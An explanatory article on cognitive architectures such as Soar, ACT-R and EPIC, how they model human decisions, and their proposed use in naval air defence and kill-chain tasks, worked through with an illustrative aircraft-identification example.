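# Cognitive architectures such as Soar: modelling human decisions and automating military operators' tasks

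## What a cognitive architecture is and what militaries want from one

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that fixes how an artificial mind stores knowledge, chooses what to do and learns. It contains nothing about any particular job until someone adds it. Psychologists use architectures to model how people think, and AI researchers use them to build software agents. Soar and ACT-R are the oldest and most widely used. Armed forces, especially those of the United States, have taken an interest in them for jobs in which a person reads sensors or instruments, works out what is happening and decides how to respond, sometimes with a weapon.

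Air defence aboard a warship is such a job. When the radar picks up an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship, a team in the combat information center (the compartment with the consoles for sensors, weapons and communications) has a few minutes to work out what it is. In *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues (2005) interviewed five air-defence specialists and modelled eleven posts in a U.S. Navy team. One person runs the radar and another watches for electronic signals from the aircraft. The identification supervisor sends an "identification friend or foe" challenge, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and on orders queries the aircraft or warns it off. Officers above them put this information together and classify the aircraft, and the missile supervisor fires only on orders. In the simulation, a cautious decision-maker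 takes at most 30 seconds to make a single judgement and an aggressive one takes at most 10.

The evidence seldom supports only one interpretation. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, list about twelve variables that a team would use to identify an aircraft and infer its intent if all were available. Two or three alone are not enough. Naval teams do not generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they look harder at one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes. A low aircraft that slows down may be getting a better fix on the ship or may have an innocent reason. A pilot who does not answer a radio warning may be attacking, may only want to harass the ship, or may lack the equipment to receive the warning.

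Crews have misjudged aircraft in both directions. The commander of the USS Stark judged an inbound aircraft harmless, and 37 U.S. sailors died. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes judged an airliner hostile and shot it down with 290 people on board. Hutchins and colleagues say these two incidents prompted their research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornet fighters within about a minute, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and missing the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his watch team could not restore it. In its own summary, the U.S. Navy blames too little integrated training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the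 cruiser, meaning subordinates who press a superior to think again. A model of a single watchstander would miss much of this, because it concerns how people work together.

### The fixed machinery and the added knowledge

In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), John Laird, one of Soar's creators, describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour. Every Soar agent runs on the same underlying code, and the people who build agents never program at that level. Someone building a simulated radar controller starts with the same memory systems and decision process as someone building a household robot, but adds different knowledge.

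This restriction makes an architecture a theory as well as a tool. If its designers could rebuild the machinery for every task, we would learn very little from a good match with human behaviour. Fitted parameters can weaken the restriction, though. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review for the U.S. military of ways to simulate people, notes that most early ACT-R models had their numerical parameters fitted to the same data the models were meant to explain, and that later ones could start from stable estimates. The review also requires the parts of an integrative architecture to work on common representations inside one framework, which excludes ad hoc bundles of separate models of vision, memory and movement.

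Much of the added knowledge consists of production rules, which are if-then units that act when their conditions match working memory. Working memory is the architecture's current picture of the situation, its goals and its intermediate results. An invented example from the watch team's job is "*if* a contact is below 10,000 feet and closing on the ship, *then* mark it as a possible threat". Working memory would already hold the contact's altitude and course, the unanswered transponder challenge and the goal of identifying the contact. Once the rule adds its mark, another rule whose conditions include that mark can act, perhaps by suggesting a radio query. Long chains of reasoning consist of many small steps like this, each of which changes the working memory that other rules match against.

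In Soar, as Laird explains, matching rules act in parallel, and each contributes a piece of knowledge about which actions are possible, which is preferable or how to carry one out. Soar then selects an "operator" in a repeating decision cycle. An operator is an action or a reasoning step, such as turning a robot, adding two numbers or, in the watch team's case, sending a warning. Most rule-based programs instead pick one matching rule and carry it out, so the rule and the action are the same thing.

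In Soar, an "operator" is a step that the program selects, but armed forces also use the word for the service member at a console. A Soar model of a human operator therefore contains many Soar operators, and the military literature uses both senses without distinguishing them.

### Where Soar and ACT-R came from

Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s as an architecture for handling many tasks by many methods. Newell came to want more from it, and in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* he called for a single set of assumptions that would account for all of cognition. His long-term collaborator Herbert Simon instead concentrated on separate programs that each simulated a limited range of behaviour, because he believed these smaller theories were enough to generalise from.

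Militaries have an obvious reason to favour Newell's side of that disagreement. A watchstander perceives, remembers, judges and talks within the same half minute, so simulating one takes more than a good theory of memory. The National Research Council reasoned similarly that simulating an individual soldier's behaviour as a whole person requires a model that combines most of the person's capacities and limits. It added that psychologists had rarely tried to build such a model.

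ACT-R developed in parallel with Soar. The psychologist John Anderson published earlier versions of his ACT theory, also built on production rules, in 1976 and 1983, and ACT-R followed in 1993. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) attributes the difference between the two to their developers' primary goals. ACT-R's developers set out mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar's mainly to build general AI agents with complex abilities, though each group has also done some of the other's work. A recent review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), points out that this difference shows in the mechanisms. In ACT-R, the time it takes to retrieve a memory depends on how active that memory is, so the architecture itself produces human-like delays. Soar's most distinctive feature is that when the program's knowledge does not settle a choice, it opens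 a smaller problem, works on that and returns the result.

Defence agencies have helped to pay for work on Soar. The project's website thanks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for their continued support.

### Three uses and three tests

A military can use a model of a human operator in at least three ways: to predict how people will perform, to stand in for a person in training, and to aid or replace a person in real work. The same program might be tried in all three roles, but success means something different in each, and a good result in one can be a fault in another.

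A navy may want to predict how a crew will cope with a new console or a smaller team before committing to the change. Planners would like to foresee results such as one that Ozkan and colleagues mention, in which redesigned watch consoles cut the air-defence team by two or three people while performance rose. A model can help with this only if it takes about as long as people do and makes the same mistakes. For example, the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress researchers found that watchstanders confused track numbers and kept their first threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information. A model that updated its assessment perfectly would not predict that behaviour.

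In *Applying the SOAR Architecture to Model Cognitive Functions in a Kill Chain*, Zhao (2016) observes that the Naval Simulation System, which the U.S. Navy uses to evaluate tactical systems and processes, leaves out the thinking of the people involved. She proposes a Soar model of their decisions to fill this gap.

The requirements for training are looser. Exercises with real ships, aircraft and weapons are very expensive, so trainees work in simulators, where people or programs have to play the absent colleagues and the enemy. Developers used COGNET, another architecture in the National Research Council's review, to model surrogate operators and opponents for submarine warfare simulators, and TacAir-Soar flew simulated combat aircraft. The program's behaviour has to be believable enough for a trainee to learn from it, but it hardly matters how the program reaches a decision or whether it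 takes 12 seconds or 14.

Ozkan and colleagues built a simulated watch team as a training aid, without using Soar or ACT-R. To test whether it was believable, they asked nine air-defence experts how realistic the changes in performance were when the simulated crew became more skilled, more experienced or more tired. For the radar controller, the average ratings out of 7 were 6.11 for the effect of skill and 5.33 for the effect of fatigue. Expert opinion is a fair test of believability, and these ratings are decent for a training aid, but they are weak evidence that the simulation can predict performance, because an expert can find an effect plausible without knowing its size. The researchers also ran the simulation 170 times with different settings to examine its predictive power, but they would need to compare the results with the recorded errors of real crews to show that it behaves like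 them.

A system that aids or replaces an operator has to be right. Holding on to a first impression is a defect in such a system, although a model that predicts human decisions must reproduce it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Large-Scale Cognitive Reasoning*, Zhao, Mooren and Derbinsky tested a small Soar prototype for identifying aircraft. They scored it by the share of correct answers on eight invented tracks and did not use human reaction times.

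Human-like processing can still be useful in an aid as a means of reducing errors. Hutchins and colleagues complain that earlier systems often added to the decision-maker's burden because they did not fit the way people think under pressure. Their own support system was meant to handle information much as experienced officers do, and they hypothesized that officers would make fewer errors as a result. The aid should still be judged by those errors, so a tool that reasoned quite unlike an officer would be better if it led to fewer of them.

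Projects drift from one use to another. Zhao wanted a model for simulation first and hoped that the research might later improve automated decision aids. This progression is natural and may save work, since researchers would not have to repeat the expert interviews and rule-writing. But a model that imitates a crew convincingly has not been shown to identify aircraft correctly, and a more faithful imitation reproduces more of the crew's mistakes.

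### The kill chain and combat identification

Much of the military work with Soar concerns decisions along the kill chain, the sequence of tasks from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. It is a chain in the sense that a break at any stage can stop the attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides it into six steps:

- **Find:** detect something that may be a target.
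- **Fix:** identify it as worth engaging and locate it precisely enough to do so.
- **Track:** keep continuous hold of it. If the track is lost, the team may have to go back to fixing or even finding.
- **Target:** choose the desired effect and the means, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
- **Engage:** confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon.
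- **Assess:** find out whether the attack had the intended effect.

The team may have only minutes to complete all of the targeting work for a fleeting target. Johnson, Green and colleagues divide the work more finely in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, listing 28 naval functions, including classifying a contact, verifying the rules of engagement and issuing the order to attack.

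The watch team was struggling with combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: allegiance at the basic level, then the type of platform, such as a fighter or a transport, and then, where possible, intent. Zhao and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds: the object's behaviour, such as its flight profile and point of origin; information that sensors gather without its cooperation; replies that depend on its cooperation, such as a transponder's; and intelligence that arrives over networks. Every kind can fail. For example, a missing reply could mean an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

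A mistake in identification affects every later step. The Gettysburg's crew misidentified a friendly aircraft, and tracking and firing on it accurately made the outcome worse. Help from a machine would therefore be most valuable in identification, but a confident wrong answer from the machine would also do great harm there.

Once a program can model one of these decisions, somebody will propose letting it make the decision. The U.S. Navy has long let a machine decide in one narrow case. Ozkan and colleagues describe the Auto-Special doctrine, a setting on Aegis warships under which the ship's combat system automatically engages a fast anti-ship missile detected very close to the ship, because human reactions are slow and prone to error at that range. They write that air defence as a whole requires human judgement because conditions vary so widely, but they also present one of their simulations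 as a way to automate most of the process and save money.

Johnson and colleagues suggest a sensible rule of thumb, that functions carrying more decision risk often need a person. But they also point out that the risk may come from the function itself or depend on the situation, which makes it hard to label each of their 28 functions "human" or "machine". Identifying a contact in the open ocean during a declared war is the same function as identifying one beside a civil air route, but the consequences of a mistake are very different, and the machine may not be able to distinguish the two situations.

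## How Soar reaches a decision

When an aircraft does not answer a warship's transponder challenge, someone on the watch team has to choose what to do next. A simulated operator built in Soar makes the same choice by repeating a short cycle. Soar's designers start from the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting a Soar operator, applying it to the current situation and then selecting another. In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) describe every task as a search, among the situations that the available steps can produce, for one that meets the goal. On their account, routine work is the same search with enough knowledge to pick the right step every time.

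Consider an invented case. Its rules and numbers are illustrative and do not come from any navy's procedures. Soar's working memory holds this description of the aircraft:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: the contact in working memory
identity:         unknown
altitude:         8,000 feet
course:           closing on the ship
range:            40 miles
transponder:      no answer
called by radio:  no
```

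The program has three Soar operators for dealing with such a contact: call it by radio, keep watching it, or report it to the officers as a threat.

### From sensor data to a choice

Each cycle starts with input. Soar puts new data from the sensors (or from a simulator) into working memory, along with anything it has just retrieved from its long-term memories. Rules that match then start to fire. Some of them only add conclusions about the situation, which Laird calls elaborations:

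```
IF    a contact is below 10,000 feet and closing on the ship
THEN  mark it "possible threat"

IF    a contact is more than 30 miles away
THEN  mark it "time to question"
```

A mark like this saves every other rule from repeating the same test. Proposal rules use the marks and the raw data to put forward Soar operators:

```
IF    a contact's identity is unknown
AND   "called by radio" is "no"
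THEN  propose call-by-radio

IF    a contact's identity is unknown
THEN  propose keep-watching

IF    a contact's identity is unknown
AND   it is marked "possible threat"
THEN  propose report-as-threat
```

Evaluation rules then judge the proposals, singly or against each other. The example has only one, a prohibition:

```
IF    a rule has proposed report-as-threat for a contact
AND   the contact's transponder has given a valid friendly answer
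THEN  prohibit report-as-threat
```

These rules need no set order, because they fire in parallel, in waves, until nothing new matches. In the example, the first wave produces both marks and the proposals to call and to keep watching, which need no mark. The second wave produces the proposal to report. The prohibition rule does not fire, because the transponder has not answered.

Everything added so far is provisional. If the aircraft climbs to 12,000 feet, Soar removes the "possible threat" mark and the proposal to report the aircraft, without needing a separate rule to delete them. Otherwise, an air defence program could keep acting on a description of the aircraft that is no longer true.

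Soar's rules supply knowledge and are not themselves actions, so a designer can easily add exceptions. Suppose the ship is keeping radio silence to hide its position. The designer can add a rule that makes call-by-radio worse than keep-watching during radio silence, without changing the rule that proposes the call. If each rule were an action, the designer would have to rewrite the calling rule's conditions for this exception and every later one. However, rules written separately may contradict each other, and according to Soar's online manual, nothing guarantees their consistency.

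Once the firing stops, a fixed procedure makes the selection. It looks only at the preferences that the rules have created, and no designer can change the order in which it considers them. The manual divides it into eight steps, in which a "candidate" is a proposed Soar operator:

| Step | Preference | What Soar does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Selects a single required candidate at once, unless a rule also prohibits it |
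| 2 | Acceptable | Collects all the candidates that rules have proposed |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes prohibited candidates |
| 4 | Reject | Removes rejected candidates |
| 5 | Better, worse | Removes any candidate that is worse than another |
| 6 | Best | Keeps only the "best" candidates, if there are any |
| 7 | Worst | Removes the "worst" candidates, unless all are "worst" |
| 8 | Indifferent, including numeric | Picks among the remaining candidates if rules have marked them as interchangeable or given them numbers |

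Soar stops as soon as one candidate is left. The order of these steps has some odd effects. For example, a candidate that is "better" than a "best" one wins, because Soar compares pairs before it looks for "best". The manual describes this as counter-intuitive, but gives the reason that knowledge about two options should outweigh knowledge about one.

If the preferences had singled out the radio call, an application rule would have carried it out:

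```
IF    the selected Soar operator is call-by-radio
THEN  create the command to call the contact
AND   change "called by radio" to "yes"
```

Changes made by application rules stay in place after the rule stops matching. This is necessary because changing the entry to "yes" removes the condition the proposal depended on. The proposal disappears, Soar deselects the radio call, and in the output phase it sends the command to the radio or the simulator. The next cycle then begins with fresh input.

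### When the rules do not settle the choice

In the example, all three candidates have only an acceptable preference, so the eight steps cannot separate them and Soar cannot yet apply any of them. It registers an impasse and opens a substate, a workspace in which it can search for the missing knowledge. Many programs would instead pick at random or stop.

Laird groups impasses into three kinds, by the kind of knowledge that has run out. In the first, no rule proposes a Soar operator, as might happen if a contact hovered over the sea and the designer had planned only for aeroplanes. In the second, there are several proposals, and the preferences either fail to separate them (a tie) or contradict each other (a conflict). The radio-silence rule would produce a conflict if another rule ranked calling above watching whenever a contact was a possible threat. In the third, Soar has selected a Soar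 operator but makes no progress with it, usually because no rule carries it out directly, though Soar may only be waiting for a slow action to finish.

The manual describes another impasse, which occurs when one rule requires a candidate and another prohibits it, or when rules require two candidates at once. New preferences cannot resolve this impasse. Some of the conflicting preferences must be removed, which often means that someone has to correct the rules.

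A substate works by the same cycle as the level above. Rules propose Soar operators, the fixed procedure selects among them, and a further impasse can open another substate below. Reasoning in a substate has access to everything in the levels above, but it cannot send commands directly to the outside world because all such commands pass through the top level, where other rules can monitor them.

Soar also keeps checking the higher levels while it works in a substate. If the transponder replies and the contact's identity changes to "friendly" halfway through, all three proposals disappear and so does the substate. Conclusions stored in the substate can also become outdated if a fact they depend on, such as the contact's course, changes. The manual's example is a robot that has decided on a long journey partly because its power reserves were full. If the reserves failed and the change did not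 reach the level where it made that decision, the robot would set off anyway. Soar therefore records which facts the stored conclusions depend on. When one of those facts changes, Soar discards the whole substate and starts a new one.

Impasses are also how Soar normally breaks up large tasks. Laird gives the example of a household robot that selects "fetch". No single rule carries out fetching, so Soar opens a substate, where other rules propose remembering the current location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these steps need substates of their own, until the steps are movements of the robot's body. A more realistic call-by-radio might break down into choosing a frequency, wording the warning, transmitting it and listening for an answer. Soar proposes each step when the situation calls for it rather than following a fixed script, so a simulated operator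 could drop the warning if the pilot radioed first.

### Looking ahead

Soar usually resolves a tie by simulating the candidates. *Part V*, the planning chapter of Soar's official tutorial, describes a general method with ready-made rules. In the substate, Soar takes each tied candidate in turn, opens a further substate, copies the current situation into it, applies the candidate to the copy and evaluates the result. It then converts the evaluation into a preference, such as "best" for a success or "reject" for a failure.

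If the steps are actions in the outside world, the designer has to supply rules that simulate their effects. The designer also has to say what counts as success. For the aircraft, these rules might be:

```
Simulating the steps
IF    the imagined step is call-by-radio
AND   "called by radio" is "no" on the copied contact
THEN  change it to "yes"
```

IF    the imagined step is report-as-threat
THEN  add "reported" to the copied contact

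Evaluating the results
IF    the copied contact is marked "time to question"
AND   "called by radio" is "yes"
THEN  evaluate the step as a success

IF    the copied contact is marked "time to question"
AND   "called by radio" is "no"
AND   the copied contact is "reported"
THEN  evaluate the step as a failure
```

Suppose that a further rule makes Soar try the report first and the radio call second. Soar copies the contact and simulates reporting it. In the simulation, the crew reports the aircraft without questioning it, although there was time to do so. This counts as a failure, so Soar gives report-as-threat a "reject" preference. The other two candidates are still tied. Soar makes a new copy and simulates the radio call, which succeeds, so it gives call-by-radio a "best" preference. This breaks the tie before Soar has evaluated keep-watching. Soar then removes the substates and selects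 call-by-radio for the real contact.

If simulating one step is not enough for an evaluation, Soar simulates a second from there, which may produce another tie and another substate. Repeating this produces a search several moves deep, as in a chess program. Laird notes that different search methods emerge depending on the program's knowledge for evaluating situations. The search takes time, which a watch team may not have. Rules in the substate can monitor how long it has taken and, if time is short, select a worse option or even a random one.

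The look-ahead can be no better than the designer's simulation. In this example, the simulation counts a call as progress whether or not anybody answers, although a pilot without the right radio cannot answer and so has an innocent reason for silence. A better simulation would include what the crew could conclude from silence.

### Turning the reasoning into a rule

Soar learns through chunking, which compiles its reasoning into a new rule as soon as the substate produces a result. Soar then doesn't have to repeat the whole search when it handles the next aircraft. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, describes how Soar traces back from the result to the facts that produced it.

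In the example, the result is the "best" preference for the radio call, which came from the evaluation "success". The rule behind that evaluation tested two facts about the copied contact. One was the "time to question" mark, which Soar had copied from the real contact, so the mark on the real contact becomes a condition of the new rule. The other was the entry "yes" under "called by radio", which existed only in the substate. Soar therefore traces further back, to the rule that simulated the call. That rule depended on the proposal to call and on the entry "no", and both of these came from the real situation, so the tracing ends there. Finally, Soar replaces this particular contact with a variable:

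```
ILLUSTRATIVE LEARNED RULE
IF    a rule has proposed call-by-radio for a contact
AND   "called by radio" is "no" for that contact
AND   the contact is marked "time to question"
THEN  give call-by-radio a "best" preference
```

The rule doesn't mention the aircraft's altitude, because nothing in the reasoning tested it, so the rule will also apply to high-flying aircraft. Soar uses the same method to learn a rule from the failed evaluation. This rule rejects report-as-threat if the crew has not called the contact and has time to question it. When the next such aircraft appears, both rules fire during the ordinary evaluation of proposals, so no tie arises and Soar selects the radio call straight away. If the aircraft is already within 30 miles, neither rule matches and Soar has to reason through the choice again.

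According to the manual, a single learned rule can replace hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents. Learned rules have also become more general. An arithmetic program that learned 1,263 narrow rules under Soar 9.4 learns 8 general ones under Soar 9.6.

Learned rules can also be wrong, sometimes in ways that would matter a great deal on a warship. Suppose the designer had recorded radio calls only when they happened, so that a contact that had not been called had no entry, and the failure rule tested for the missing entry on the copied contact. By default, Soar leaves tests for something missing from the substate out of the learned rule, because it has no clear way to determine when the thing would be missing. The learned rule would then reject report-as-threat for every contact beyond 30 miles, including one that had ignored four radio calls. Soar has an optional filter that blocks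 learning from such reasoning, but in some agents it stops all learning.

The tutorial contains a real case of the same kind, in the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Soar simulates moving one missionary alone, finds that this fails, and learns to reject any move of one missionary from that position, even though the move is safe if a cannibal goes too. This faulty rule can prevent Soar from reaching the solution. Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it with a small change to one hand-written rule.

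Bad evaluations also cause trouble, since "chunking is only as good as the problem solving", as Soar's tutorial puts it. When the tutorial adds a rough score to the puzzle (the more people across the river, the better), Soar finds a solution much faster. With chunking switched on, the same score makes performance worse because Soar turns its occasional errors into permanent rules.

Chunking also cannot learn from every substate, because a learned rule must always give the result that the original reasoning would have given. If Soar made any choice in the substate at random or by numeric preferences, the same reasoning might end differently next time, so Soar does not add the rule. For example, if Soar used a random choice to model the simulated pilot answering the radio in six cases out of ten, it could still use the look-ahead to decide, but would not learn a rule from it.

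This restriction is awkward for combat identification, where most of the evidence is uncertain, but it still allows some reasoning about probabilities. Laird has built agents that calculate an expected value in a substate and learn a rule with that value as its starting point. However, calculations can make a learned rule too specific. If the reasoning does arithmetic in an intermediate step, Soar has to fix the numbers involved, so a look-ahead that computed the aircraft's position a minute later might yield a rule that applied only at a range of exactly 40 miles. The example avoids this by marking the contact "time to question" before the look-ahead begins.

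Chunking is off by default in Soar. There is a good case for leaving it off during operations in a program that advises on threats, or at least for having someone inspect each learned rule before the program uses it.

### Learned numbers and fixed prohibitions

Soar can also learn about choices from reward. The manual's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes evaluation rules that give a proposed Soar operator a number estimating its future reward. If several of these rules match, Soar adds their numbers, so 2.3 from one rule and −1 from another total 1.3. After each such choice, Soar adjusts the numbers using the reward received and its new estimate of future reward.

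This could help with the aircraft after the crew has radioed it and received no reply. At that point, call-by-radio is no longer a candidate, the learned rules no longer match, and keep-watching ties with report-as-threat. A designer could give both options numeric preferences and let the program practise on simulated contacts, rewarding it for each correct outcome.

Soar uses these numbers only in the last of the eight steps, to choose among candidates that have survived the first seven. Prohibitions take effect in the third step, so if a contact's transponder gives a valid friendly answer, report-as-threat is ruled out however large a number it has built up through practice. Laird concludes that designers can exclude dangerous actions from the start with hand-written rules, instead of relying on reward to keep a program away from them, and that leaving only the uncertain cases to learning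 makes it faster and less risky.

A designer who wants to firmly rule out a candidate should use "prohibit" rather than "reject". Soar considers required candidates before rejected ones, so it still selects a candidate that one rule requires and another rejects. If the second rule prohibits the candidate instead, Soar reaches an impasse and does not select it.

This guarantee holds, however, only when the prohibiting rule matches, which depends on what working memory contains. The rule in the example does not protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. The prohibition also applies to a named Soar operator rather than to an outcome, so if the designer later added a Soar operator that alerted the whole strike group, the designer would have to write a separate prohibition for it.

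By default, Soar treats numeric preferences as weights in a random choice, so the program may act differently in two identical situations. When every remaining candidate has a number, no tie arises, so Soar never opens the substate in which it would have looked ahead. The tutorial advises against marking options as interchangeable merely because nobody knows which is better. For the same reason, a designer should be wary of attaching numbers to choices that deserve deliberation.

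### Knowledge outside the rules

Soar stores its knowledge of how to do things as rules. It keeps facts and experiences in separate long-term memories, partly because matching rules against working memory becomes slower as working memory grows. Laird uses an exercise to show how these memories work together. The task is to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw the sister of the person it now names. A Soar agent rotates an image of the word to get "MOM", looks up who its mother's sister is in its memory of facts, and then retrieves its latest memory of her from its stored experiences.

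Semantic memory holds facts, such as the cruising altitude of an airliner. A rule supplies a partial description, and Soar retrieves the fact that fits it best. It favours facts that it has used recently or often and those linked to what is in working memory, a scheme that comes from ACT-R. Facts enter semantic memory only when the designer loads them or the agent deliberately stores them.

Soar's episodic memory automatically stores a snapshot of the top level after every decision. A simulated operator could retrieve the last snapshot showing an aircraft on a particular course, then step through later ones to see what the aircraft did. People can use the same record to reconstruct why the program acted as it did, which would be valuable after a mistaken report.

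The spatial-visual system holds images and three-dimensional scenes. It can project an object along a path and detect whether the object will hit something, which would be laborious with symbols alone. In the aircraft example, the system could extend the contact's track to calculate how close the aircraft would pass to the ship.

Chunking does not work well with knowledge from the fact and experience memories. Facts can change after Soar has learned a rule from them, and Soar cannot access the reasons a memory was retrieved at a particular moment. A rule learned with the help of a retrieved fact may therefore omit the fact it depended on.

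### How long a decision takes

Newell sorted mental processes by how long they take in people, and Laird maps Soar's levels onto Newell's scale. Matching a rule or retrieving a memory corresponds to about 10 milliseconds. A full decision cycle corresponds to about 100 milliseconds, Newell's level of the single deliberate act, and work in substates to anything over about a second.

With look-ahead, the aircraft example takes roughly eight decisions, counting those that end in an impasse, or about 0.8 seconds on Newell's scale. Once Soar has learned the two rules, it needs a single decision, or 0.1 seconds. People also get faster with practice, but these figures leave out the time spent reading the display and speaking into the radio. They also depend on how the designer divided up the task, so a modeller who wants to predict a watchstander's reaction time has to justify that division separately.

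Laird cautions that these times do not describe the running program, which can be hundreds to thousands of times faster. At a thousand times the speed, the whole look-ahead would take less than a millisecond. That speed is useful in a decision aid, but a simulated operator would respond implausibly fast unless the designer slowed it down. Laird says Soar must complete each cycle in about 50 milliseconds to act in real time, and he reports that it does so even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

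Laird finds it too simple to equate Soar's rules with fast, intuitive thinking and its substates with slow, deliberate thinking, the two systems that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Kahneman counts reading a billboard as fast thinking, but in Soar it would take several decisions and several retrievals from memory.

### What Soar still lacks

In 1987, Newell and colleagues listed important abilities that Soar did not yet have, including deliberate planning, learning new tasks, creating new ways to represent a task, recovering from over-general rules and interacting with an outside environment. Soar has since gained some of these abilities. By 2022, researchers had run Soar on more than 20 real-world robots, and a Soar agent called Rosie could learn new tasks from an instructor's spoken or written explanations.

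In May 2022, Laird rated Soar against a list of abilities that he considers important for human-like agents, many of them taken from Newell. He counts 16 abilities, but the list has 15. Eight get a "yes", including flexible behaviour, pursuit of goals, real-time operation and reasoning about the past and future. Five get a "partial": language, learning from experience, life in a social community, reasoning about one's own reasoning, and emotion. Two get a "no", which means that no Soar agent has shown the ability at all: a sense of self, and the core and common-sense knowledge that people bring to every task. Laird said he would keep updating the paper, so the scores may have changed.

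Laird's view of Soar is less favourable than his scores. A "yes" often means that several agents have the ability, which does not prove that it would work in every task an agent might face, and he accepts that a harsher judge would mark many of the entries "partial". After forty years of work on Soar, he feels that it still lacks something essential, above all the ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent across many tasks. Rosie makes very little further progress without close guidance from a person.

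Because Soar lacks common sense, anyone modelling a watchstander has to supply everything a sailor would take for granted, for example that airliners follow published routes or that a lost pilot may fly erratically. Soar's lack of a sense of self is harder to work around. A Soar agent has no explicit account of its own capabilities to consult before taking on a task. Impasses fill part of this gap because they occur when the rules produce no answer or contradictory ones, but they don't occur when the rules produce a single wrong answer. If the crew's equipment attaches a friendly transponder reply to the wrong contact, the preferences may still single out one Soar operator, and Soar will carry it out without opening a substate to reconsider.

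## Choosing an architecture and checking it against human behaviour

Soar, unlike a human watchstander, can hold an aircraft's altitude in working memory for an hour. To predict the watchstander's mistakes, a modeller therefore needs an architecture with human limits, and has to choose which limits matter. The main alternatives to Soar are ACT-R and EPIC (Executive-Process Interactive Control). The psychologists David Meyer and David Kieras developed EPIC to model people doing several tasks at once.

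### What each architecture predicts

Suppose a watchstander is typing a query about one aircraft when a second appears on the display. At the same moment, an officer asks for a third aircraft's altitude, which someone reported a few minutes ago. The three architectures make different predictions about this scene.

In EPIC, the delays come from perception and movement. Any number of rules can fire together in each 50-millisecond cycle, but the eyes can look at only one place at a time and both hands share a single motor processor. According to the National Research Council, an EPIC model detects a new symbol after about 50 milliseconds and might need another 150 to recognise it as a particular letter. A rule can then trigger a keystroke, which has to wait if the hands are busy. EPIC would predict how long the second aircraft goes unattended, but it would do little to explain the forgotten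 altitude, because the version the Council reviewed had a working memory of unlimited capacity and duration.

ACT-R fires one rule at a time, and a simple internal step usually takes 50 milliseconds. Its working memory is a fixed set of small buffers. If the altitude is no longer in a buffer, the model has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which takes time and may fail. ACT-R would therefore predict a slow answer, a wrong one or none.

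Soar predicts what the watchstander will do next, given everything he knows about the ship's procedures and the situation. Laird acknowledges that its unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory. Soar also learns faster than people do. It uses a new rule as soon as it learns it, whereas ACT-R has to learn the same rule several times before preferring it to the old ones. When Soar researchers tried to model human skill learning closely, they had to change the architecture so that it needed repetition too.

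| Architecture | Main source of human-like limits | Military question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | The knowledge the modeller supplies | What will a trained pilot or commander do over a long, changing mission? |
| ACT-R | Memory, and one rule at a time | How often will an operator forget or mix up reports, and how much slower is recall after an interruption? |
| EPIC | Eyes, hands and voice | Can one person work this console in the time available? |

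A modeller can combine architectures. Researchers have joined Soar's decision process to EPIC's perceptual and motor components, and the National Research Council reports that the combination matched data on people doing two tasks at once as accurately as EPIC alone. This helps anyone who wants a simulated operator that has knowledge and can also perceive and act. The result is less useful to psychology, because Soar and EPIC choose actions quite differently and researchers could not tell from the data which was closer to a person.

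### How ACT-R calculates forgetting

ACT-R gives every stored memory a number called its base-level activation, which is higher the more often and the more recently the person has used the memory. With the usual rate of decay, the formula for the activation B is:

```
B = ln( sum of t^-0.5 )
```

Here t is the number of seconds since one use of the memory, and the sum runs over all its uses. The time needed to retrieve the memory is then:

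```
retrieval time = F × e^-B
```

F is a constant, in seconds, that converts activation into time. Suppose it is 0.35 seconds, and that a watchstander heard a report of an aircraft's altitude 100 seconds ago and used it again 10 seconds ago:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: recalling a report

Uses 10 s and 100 s ago
sum  = 0.316 + 0.100 = 0.416
B    = ln(0.416) = -0.88
time = 0.35 × e^0.88 = 0.84 s

300 s later, with no further use
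sum  = 0.057 + 0.050 = 0.107
B    = ln(0.107) = -2.24
time = 0.35 × e^2.24 = 3.3 s
```

Recall is about four times slower when the watchstander hasn't looked at the report for five minutes. If the watchstander had glanced at it again 10 seconds before the officer's question, he or she would have answered in 0.83 seconds, so a console that keeps the altitude in view could save a lot of time.

Laird says base-level activation represents how likely a memory is to be useful in future, and people are more likely to need something again if they have needed it often and recently. According to Lebiere, in *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, the formula also reproduces the typical curves of how people forget and how they improve with practice.

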